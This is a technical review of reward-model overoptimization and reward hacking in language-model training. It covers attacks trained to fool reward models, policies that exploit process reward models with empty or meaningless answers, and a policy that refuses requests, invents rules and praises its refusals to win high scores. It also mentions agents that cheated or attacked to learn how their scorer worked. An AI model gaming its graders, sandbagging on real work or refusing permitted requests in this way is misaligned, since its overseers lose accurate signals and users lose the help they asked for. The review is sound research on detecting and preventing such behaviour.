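Researchers usually measure how hard someone has optimized against a judge by the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses this measure to study how a reward model's score can keep rising while an independent measure of quality declines. KL divergence puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale, and it has a simple relation to how rare an error is.

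Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of output with probability p, and the optimized policy writes it with probability s. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of every output of that kind by s/p and of every other output by (1 − s)/(1 − p). Its divergence is

s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

As s approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the first becomes ln(1/p). Making an output with probability 1% nearly certain therefore takes about 4.6 nats. Making a one-in-a-million output nearly certain takes about 13.8, only three times as many nats for an output 10,000 times rarer. Producing that output half the time takes 6.2 nats.

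*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats on the divergence for best-of-n, alongside similar bounds for other measures of distance. The true divergence can be lower. In examples from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), it levels off while the bound keeps growing, because raising n changes nothing once the sampler picks the top-scoring output every time.

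For best-of-n, the number of samples is a more practical measure than the divergence.

| Starting probability of the output | Nats to make it nearly certain | Samples for a 99% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 459 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 4,603 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 4.6 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 4.6 billion | 0.0001% |

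The number of samples grows much faster down the table than the number of nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning at a divergence of Δ by setting n to e^Δ. By that rule, a training run that moves the model 20 nats corresponds to about 485 million samples for every request. No developer would draw that many, so reinforcement learning can reach errors that best-of-n cannot reach in practice.

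But reinforcement learning still has to find the judge's error, and the divergence doesn't measure how hard that is. Suppose six stylistic habits each occur independently in 10% of the starting policy's answers, so that one answer in a million has all six. If the judge overrates only answers with all six, a run that draws 76,800 answers from the starting policy has about a 7% chance of including even one. If the judge instead adds a little to the score for each habit, the policy is rewarded for them from the first step and can acquire all six. A final policy that has acquired all six is 13.8 nats from the start in both cases.

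A KL penalty does little to stop the second policy, because at a weight of 0.1 it subtracts only about 1.4 points for a move of 13.8 nats. The judge's protection against the first policy is that the combination is hard to find.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a general limit on how much optimization can change a judge's average error. If the judge's scoring errors all lie in a range of width M, a policy that moves d nats can't change the average by more than M · √(d/2). This limit is useful only for very light optimization. At 0.02 nats, it is a tenth of M. At 2 nats, which best-of-n can reach with 20 samples, it equals M, and the average could never change by more than that anyway.

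A policy that moves further also doesn't necessarily exploit the judge more. Wahi considers three equally likely outputs. All are worthless, but the judge wrongly gives one of them a score of 1, so the average error starts at 0.33. Moving the policy 0.28 nats toward one of the other outputs lowers the error to 0.15, while moving it only 0.013 nats toward the overrated output raises the error to 0.40.

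He also works out an example with five outputs, whose average quality is 0.31 before any selection. One judge overrates two outputs that together make up 4% of what the generator writes. Under best-of-n with this judge, quality rises to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls toward 0.10 as n grows. Another judge overrates a worthless output that the generator writes half the time, and quality falls immediately, to 0.05 at n = 4. Even a weak search can therefore lower quality when the judge overrates a bad output that the generator writes often.

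### Training a policy to cause errors

Ordinary training and a deliberate attack can find very different numbers of errors in a judge, even when they use the same algorithm and the same amount of computing. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues measured the difference in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used a large published reward model as the reference standard and trained two smaller ones on its preferences, changing only the random order of the training data. They then attacked one of the two.

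Their attacker is a policy that earns

r₁ − λ · r₂,

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from the other one and λ is between 8 and 12. An answer that lowers r₂ by 1 point is therefore worth as much as one that raises r₁ by about 10. The policy gets this reward only if r₁ is above the average for the starting policy's answers to the same request, and a much lower reward otherwise.

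Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores higher than the other answer in the pair with the reward model but lower with the reference standard. The strict criterion requires the attacker's answer to score above average with the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the reference standard. If quality follows a bell curve, an answer that far below average is among the worst 2.5%. The table gives success rates on test requests from an experiment with 128 requests.

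| Search | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to cause errors | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

The trained attacker needed only four attempts per request, while the synonym and style attacks had at least 50. TextFooler's 18.8% success rate is mostly an artefact of the standard criterion, and the attack never succeeded under the strict one. Replacing a few words with synonyms leaves an answer about as good as the original, so two judges can easily disagree about which is better.

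For the second row, the researchers trained an ordinary policy for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. It still mostly wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training the attacker took no more computing than ordinary policy training in these experiments, about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so the large gap in success comes from what the training rewards. When the researchers gave the two reward models equal weight, the attack's strict success rate on training requests fell from 92.9% with the full method to 16.4%. When they also dropped the requirement of an above-average score, the attack never succeeded.

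This is the best evidence for the view, held by critics of the comparison with image classifiers, that ordinary optimization is a much weaker search for errors than an attack. But it comes from one kind of small reward model and a run of 150 steps, and a longer run might find more errors.

The attack also worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues summarize its success rate as over 80%. Human raters, who judged about 50 pairs for each figure, put it at 100%, 83% and 79% respectively. Replacing the human raters with either of two language models gave mostly similar results, but with one of them the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was only 24%. The researchers suspect that the attacks also fool language models used as judges, which would make the success rates based on their judgments too low.

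Ordinary over-optimization succeeded against the same three models 20%, 24% and 18% of the time, according to the human ratings. These rates are higher than the 7.6% in the controlled experiment, but optimization may not be the cause, because human ratings are noisy and reward models also disagree with people about ordinary pairs. The synonym attack, which barely changes an answer, succeeded 13% to 20% of the time by the same measure.

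Answers that fooled one of the two larger models did not fool the other. Keeping a judge's scores secret should therefore make it harder to attack, but a policy in training always receives them.

A toy experiment in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* shows that ordinary training can do a lot of damage when a judge's flaw is easy to reach. In a word game, a language model gives a clue, and a partner picks words that resemble it. The true score is how many of six good words the partner picks before picking one of four bad words. The judge is a program that predicts this score but ignores two of the bad words.

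With a flawless judge, training produced a true score of 3.29. With the flawed judge, the true score was 2.78, but the judge gave 4.22 and was right about only 43% of the clues. When training included a bonus for fooling the judge, the true score dropped to 1.73, while the judge gave 4.00 and its accuracy fell to 25%. A best-of-n search also did worse with the bonus, and the judge's accuracy fell from 35% to 14%.

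Ordinary training made this judge wrong more than half the time, whereas over-optimization rarely caused clear errors in Bukharin and colleagues' controlled experiment. The likely reason is that almost any clue in the word game gives the model a chance to benefit from the two ignored words. The model trained without a bonus for fooling the judge still played fairly well, losing about half a word per game because of the flaw. Adding the bonus made it lose another whole word per game.

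### Where reinforcement learning found what gradients missed

A search with more information can still find less if it has fewer outputs to choose from. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a written solution instead of only the final answer. Two of the models, from Skywork, estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, so the paper used the score after the last step. A third, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, so the paper used the lowest score of any step.

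The researchers first used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the search represents each position as a mixture of all possible tokens, adjusts the mixture, and gradually forces it toward a single token. The researchers then added the resulting tokens to flawed solutions that they had not used in the search.

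| Process reward model | Average score before | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

These averages are rough, because the researchers searched on only eight solutions and tested on another eight. The result for the Qwen model is also poor evidence that it is robust. The search was meant to raise the average score the model gave, but on the eight solutions used in the search, that average fell from 0.658 to 0.437. A better search should at least have found tokens that didn't lower the score, if any exist.

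Reinforcement learning then succeeded where the token search had failed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with the Qwen model's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 and the share of correct answers fell to 0%. The policy had learned to reply to every problem with the same introductory sentence, which contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong steps for the reward model to detect.

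The policy had less information about the reward model than the token search had, but it controlled the whole text. The token search had to leave the flawed solution in place, and a single wrong step kept the total down because the lowest step score counts. The policy could leave the solution out. Robustness to additions at a fixed place in a text is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a policy that writes the whole text, even when the person choosing the additions can read the judge's weights.

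Training on the smaller Skywork model also raised the score, from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the trained policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy averaged 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording alone.

A test without any search would have missed this dependence on style, because rewording ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. The researchers conclude that process reward models mainly detect fluency. That may be too strong, since the experiments cover only three reward models, and one of them, the Qwen model, penalized wrong numbers heavily.

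The weakness of the policy is a more serious limit. It has 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the AIME problems at the start, so it had hardly any chance of raising its score by giving better answers. The attacker in Go was in the same position when it started with no skill against KataGo. A policy that can solve the problems could raise its score either by solving them or by exploiting the judge, and these experiments don't show which it would learn to do. The collapse on the Qwen model would also be easy to prevent, because a short program could reject any reply that contains no answer.

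### Which errors ordinary training finds first

Lyu and colleagues examined how often a policy must encounter a judge's error before training reinforces it, and how much the policy's own ability matters. They based their predictions on exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produces a flawed type of answer multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that type. The exposures below are the number of undeserved rewards per training step of 256 answers.

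To separate the two factors, they planted 14 types of empty answer in the policy's earlier training data, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies and rotated the rates so that each type had a different rate in each policy. The judge's false-positive rate for a type stayed the same throughout. Reinforcement learning then ran for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. They counted a type as exploited when wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

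The type with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the type with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited type did not rank highest on either the false-positive rate or the policy's own rate. Six further runs tested exposure more directly. In each, the researchers planted only two types, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either the false-positive rate or the policy's own rate predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

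The false-positive rate is still useful for predicting whether a policy will exploit a type at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited type had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure improves on the false-positive rate most when a judge often accepts something that the policy seldom writes.

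Exposure also predicts when exploitation starts. No type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time a type needed to take hold. On the fitted curve, a type that earns 2 undeserved rewards per step takes hold after about 140 steps, and one that earns 4 takes about 70. The types that took hold first had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so a few lucky acceptances are not enough, at least at this learning rate.

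The unmodified policy produced only 19 such answers in 174,760. Even if a judge had accepted them all, they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times too few. If the fitted curve held that far outside the measured range, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps. That delay would protect a judge in a run of 300 steps, but perhaps not in a very long one.

### Why the policy exploited only hard problems

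All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original policy solved them, about 17% of the time for the hard group and 76% for the easy group. Policies with planted answers exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. Some types did not spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4.

The training method explains much of this. For each problem, the policy writes eight answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets an advantage of

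√(7(1 − q)/(8q)),

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. These rates give advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7.

How often the judge rejects an exploit also matters, because training makes an exploit more common only if it passes more often than the policy's average answer. The better the policy is at its task, the more often the exploit has to pass. Suppose the judge accepts an empty answer half the time. On hard problems, where the average answer passes 20% of the time, training makes the empty answer more common. On easy problems, the average answer passes 64% of the time, so training makes the empty answer rarer.

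The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But difficulty as an explanation also fits the collapse on AIME problems, where the policy received almost no reward for honest attempts.

Once most answers in a group use one exploit, they likewise raise the average, so another exploit can beat it only if the judge accepts that exploit more often. In six runs, a second type of empty answer took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure therefore predicts where exploitation begins, but the false-positive rate becomes more important for where it ends.

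Blocking the first exploit delays exploitation only briefly if others are nearly as easy to find. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the type of exploit that had taken hold first. Another type took its place, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

The experiment was limited to one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the earlier training examples in most runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two types. The 14 types were already known, and a larger policy could find errors that nobody has listed. The exposure threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with three judges that played no part in setting it, but those runs used the same starting policies.

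### When a weak search protects a judge

For best-of-n, a developer can estimate the risk of drawing an answer that the judge badly overrates before using the judge. Suppose people check 4,000 of the generator's ordinary answers and find no such answers. The true rate is then below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-16 sampler has at most about a 1.2% chance of drawing a badly overrated answer, however highly the judge would score it. With 1,000 samples, the chance could be as high as 53%. The check is therefore good evidence that the judge can be trusted at n = 16, but weak evidence at n = 1,000.

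If errors cluster on a few difficult requests, the sampler's overall error rate will be lower, but the audit will provide little information about those requests. The estimate is also reliable only if the people who check the answers can recognize a bad one.

Such an audit protects a judge for less time under reinforcement learning, because the policy changes as it trains. An exploit that was absent from the first 4,000 answers may become common if the judge rewards each step toward it. The protection lasts longest when the policy can already do most of the task, the judge doesn't reward small moves toward an exploit, and the run is short. But developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a policy things it can't yet do well, and train for as long as the score keeps rising.

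All of these estimates assume that the policy finds a judge's errors by chance, which becomes less plausible as models learn to reason about how they are graded. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by an OpenAI model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI agents that joined an attack on another company most often did so to learn how their scorer worked. Neither case shows a policy fooling a learned judge during training, but the same kind of reasoning could help a policy do so.

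Reasoning can make a rare exploit common before training has ever rewarded it. Suppose a policy would write an exploit by chance once in ten million answers, but reasoning from the grading instructions that the exploit would probably pass raises the rate to 1%. The KL divergence needed to make the exploit nearly certain then falls from 16.1 nats to 4.6. If the judge always accepts the exploit, a run with 256 answers per step earns about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step, which is above the level at which Lyu and colleagues' policies began to exploit their judges. An audit of a weaker policy, or one that reasons less, would have put the exploit's rate near zero.

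A policy that reasons this way may also detect that its answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues had to supply that information with a second reward model. But training still rewards the policy for high scores rather than for errors themselves. If honest work passes more often than the exploit, training will favour honest work, as it did on the easy mathematics problems. The danger is greatest on tasks where the policy is better at predicting the judge's verdict than at doing the work.

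## Whether a more accurate judge is harder to fool

A judge that understands a task better makes fewer mistakes for a policy to find, so clean accuracy and accuracy under optimization might be expected to rise together. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) states that, for image generators, reward models that predict human preferences less accurately should be easier to exploit because they depend more on superficial features. The weak-features example suggests the opposite, since its classifier reached 99.87% clean accuracy by relying on the features that an attacker could change. A judge may likewise gain accuracy from length, tone or layout, which often accompany good work but are easy to fake.

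How easily a judge can be fooled depends largely on whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of outputs. A good output passes 70% of the time and a bad one 30%, however the policy words them, so training favours good outputs. Now suppose another judge is right 90% of the time but accepts every bad output that contains a certain phrase. The policy can learn to use the phrase, and the 90% figure soon no longer describes the judge's accuracy on the policy's outputs.

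*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests this idea with monitors, which are judges that flag cheating during training. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

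A policy finds an exploitable pattern more easily when the pattern accompanies good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four biases in a judge on each of two tasks. These are the eight cases that *Checking the Checkers* describes. Each bias gave a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Early in training, the researchers divided the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer. On medical requests, exploitation began after 68 steps when this ratio was 1.02, after 91 steps when it was 0.91 and after 460 steps when it was 0.57. On the other task, policies exploited three biases, and again they exploited the ones with higher ratios sooner. This is probably because training for good answers also makes the features that accompany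 them more common. Six runs are few, but they suggest that a cue that helps a judge on ordinary outputs is also one that a policy will exploit early.

### Fewer errors of the same kinds

The best evidence that accuracy protects a judge comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy four times, once for each combination of request type (medical or science) and judge (the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI). Each request came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as stating a particular fact. The judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. The researchers first measured how often each judge agreed with the majority vote of three frontier models.

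The paper defines an exploitation rate to track reward hacking during training. Every 25 steps, the rate is calculated as the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. Newly credited criteria are those the judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if any panel member accepts it.

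| Domain and judge | Agreement with the panel | Share of all criteria wrongly credited | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, stronger | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weaker | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, stronger | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the stronger judge's 15% exploitation rate may be ordinary error, even though the judge has 92% agreement with the panel. Before training, the policy's medical answers earned about 29% of the rubric weight from the panel. The stronger judge wrongly credited 4.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%, so it credited about 31% in all, and roughly 16% of its credits were wrong. By the same calculation, 31% of the weaker judge's credits were wrong. These estimates are rough, partly because they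 count errors against the panel's majority, while the exploitation rate requires all three members to agree. Still, the stronger judge's exploitation rate stayed near its estimate, while the weaker judge's rose to about twice its own.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weaker judge's own scores kept rising to the end, so the decline couldn't be detected from them.

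Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, draw ten answers per request, and compute how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write answers like these without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

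The two judges made nearly the same mix of errors, though the weaker judge made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, only some of which the answer met. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with stating something it only implied. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. This mix also hardly varied between domains or during training. Language models described and sorted the errors, and such broad categories could hide differences, but the simplest reading is that the stronger judge has the same weaknesses as the weaker one and makes fewer errors.

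The comparison is limited because each setting had only one run, and GPT-OSS-120B differs from GPT-4o-mini in more than accuracy, since it reasons before it answers. GPT-OSS-120B also matched human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its supposed errors may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind in agreement with experts, on a scale where a perfect match is 100, yet the two judges differed greatly in how much they were exploited.

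Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared more judges on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The table shows the results of training a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against each of seven judges.

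| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |

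More accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 judge-policy pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and how far the policy fooled the judge was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the best judge ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. The policies also could gain little by getting more answers right in such short runs. When Wang rewarded truly correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by only about 5 points and the smaller one by no detectable amount.

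Perhaps a judge is protected by its lead over the policy, and accuracy only appears to help because better judges have a larger lead. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance count against this. In one, the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters faced the smaller policy, and the one with 7 billion faced a policy with 1.5 billion. The smaller judge had the larger lead but was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues' results also count against this explanation, because policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters raised the weaker judge's exploitation rate by about as much as the original policy did. But Wang concedes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

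### A judge that applies an incomplete rubric correctly

Training against the stronger judge still raised the policy's score without making its answers better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's medical answers before and after training. Panel models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests. When the same models graded without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

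The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims. The 92% agreement figure doesn't measure this problem because it counts only errors about listed criteria. By that measure, a judge is correct to give full marks to an answer that meets every criterion but also makes three false claims the rubric doesn't cover.

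The grading without rubrics was not neutral either, because its instructions made conciseness one of the qualities to score and ranked a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. That may exaggerate the decline, though probably not the loss of factual correctness. Overall quality also fell less with the more accurate judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, by a slightly different count, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

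### More accurate and easier to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that making a judge of mathematics answers more accurate could make training go worse. They began with programs that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but on average they reject 14% of right answers, for example because "3 hours" doesn't match "180 minutes". The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

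A policy trained on the verdicts of an off-the-shelf model in this role averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to verify answers. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned model peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the policy's training reward jumped while its reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

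Huang and colleagues also built a set of wrong answers designed to look acceptable to a verifier and tested many verifiers on it. The last column of the table is a plain average over six of the 13 kinds of answer in the set.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Constructed wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, off the shelf | 0.68 | 0.49 | 18% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 22% |
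| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 31% |
| General-Verifier 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1% |
| xVerify 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% |

Neither precision nor recall predicts the last column. General-Verifier has the same precision as the larger xVerify model but accepts about 34 times as many of the constructed answers. The two xVerify models give a verdict directly, while the rest write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning, and that training only for a right-or-wrong verdict teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. An accurate verifier can still be robust. When they trained a policy with the larger xVerify model, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

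The results on constructed answers don't fully explain what happened in training either. The off-the-shelf model accepted 18% of these answers, yet no policy exploited it. It also accepted meaningless text 21% of the time, compared with 11% for the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf model's flaws. That is plausible but incomplete, since the same policy found similar flaws in the fine-tuned model.

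Larger models aren't always harder to fool, although the larger of Tiwari and colleagues' two Skywork models was far harder to fool with added tokens than the smaller. On Huang and colleagues' full set, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, but the version specialized for mathematics accepted 12.0%. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and the other altered to gain an undeserved score. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse on most kinds of alteration than models with 3 and 8 billion. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

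### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found at first that judges that reason did fairly well as training signals, even though their written reasoning might give a policy something to steer. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference standard for general requests and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. In the table, an agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

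| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
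| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Here, agreement with the reference judge does not predict whether a policy's gains last. The two judges with 4 billion parameters differ in agreement by less than one point, but only the one that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning produced policies with lasting gains. A larger judge without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

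The researchers then read roughly 100 answers from the most successful policy. In every one, it declined the request, invented a rule against answering, and praised its own refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to warn against this behaviour. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a public test called Arena-Hard. On that test's creative-writing tasks, the policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

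The judges that reasoned did not stop reward hacking. The policies trained against them fooled the reference judge too, which made the hacking look like progress. Liu and colleagues measured both agreement and training outcomes against that same judge, so neither figure could reveal a weakness that the small judges had learned from it. A perfect copy of the reference judge would score 100 for agreement and be exactly as easy to fool.

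GPT-OSS-120B is also the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where its exploitation rate did not rise. Differences in the setup may explain this. With a rubric, the judge answers narrow questions about an answer's content, and a refusal meets few of the criteria. An overall score is more easily swayed by claims in the answer about what the request allowed. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a small KL penalty and stopped their medical runs after about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' runs, which had no penalty, the reference judge's scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a longer run against the rubrics might have led to more exploitation.

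### Whose outputs the accuracy figure covers

An accuracy figure can also mislead when it was measured on outputs unlike those the judge will later score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits judges that decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is harmful. In earlier tests, such judges had agreed closely with people. Researchers collected four models' replies to 100 harmful requests, sent either plainly or using four automated attacks, and obtained 6,642 human-verified labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges did little better than guessing. For one judge scoring one model's replies, AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

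The judges also did badly on replies to plain requests, where one judge was right only 45% of the time for one model, so the attacks alone don't explain the errors. The way the researchers chose replies probably matters more. People labeled only the replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, because labeling the rest would have cost too much.

Suppose each of two judges wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless replies, and 25 of these errors are the same. Each judge classifies 95% of the harmless replies correctly. But if the researchers keep only the 50 that the first judge flagged, the second judge classifies only half of them correctly. Real judges do share errors. For three of the four judges in the audit, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

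The audit therefore doesn't show that these judges perform near chance on all replies. But optimization also selects replies using a judge, so the audit may be a better guide to how judges perform under optimization than a test on ordinary replies. One of the attacks worked like best-of-n and drew up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false positives.

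The choice of outputs used to measure accuracy also explains much of the conflict between the rubric and mathematics results. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their judges on the untrained policy's own answers, and training mostly increased the frequency of kinds of error already present in those answers. The more accurate judge made fewer such errors, so the policy had less to exploit. Wang also measured accuracy on the policies' own answers, and it again predicted how far a policy could fool the judge.

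Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on a strong reasoning model's answers that the rules had rejected. Scoring well on these depends mainly on recognizing correct answers in unusual forms. A strong model hardly ever submits a lone symbol as its answer. If one in 10,000 answers were a lone symbol, a verifier that switched from rejecting all of them to accepting all of them would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Fine-tuning could easily gain more than that on unusual formats, so the verifier would score higher even though it had become easier to exploit.

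When two judges are tested on the current policy's outputs, against a standard that doesn't share their errors, the more accurate one will usually be harder to fool. The test has to include the outputs that the judges score highest, because training reinforces those. Its results also go out of date as training changes the policy. GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement was measured on the untrained policy's medical answers, and by the end of training the whole panel rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited.

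## Whether finding and training on a judge's errors repairs it

To repair a judge by adversarial training, developers search for outputs that it scores wrongly, establish the right verdict on each one, and retrain the judge with these outputs added to its data. They then repeat the search on the retrained judge. Mądry and colleagues used the same procedure on image classifiers, where it greatly raised adversarial accuracy but lowered clean accuracy and left many errors.

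Labeling takes time because someone has to decide whether each rewritten answer is still bad. Most recent methods avoid this work by producing outputs whose correct verdict is known in advance.

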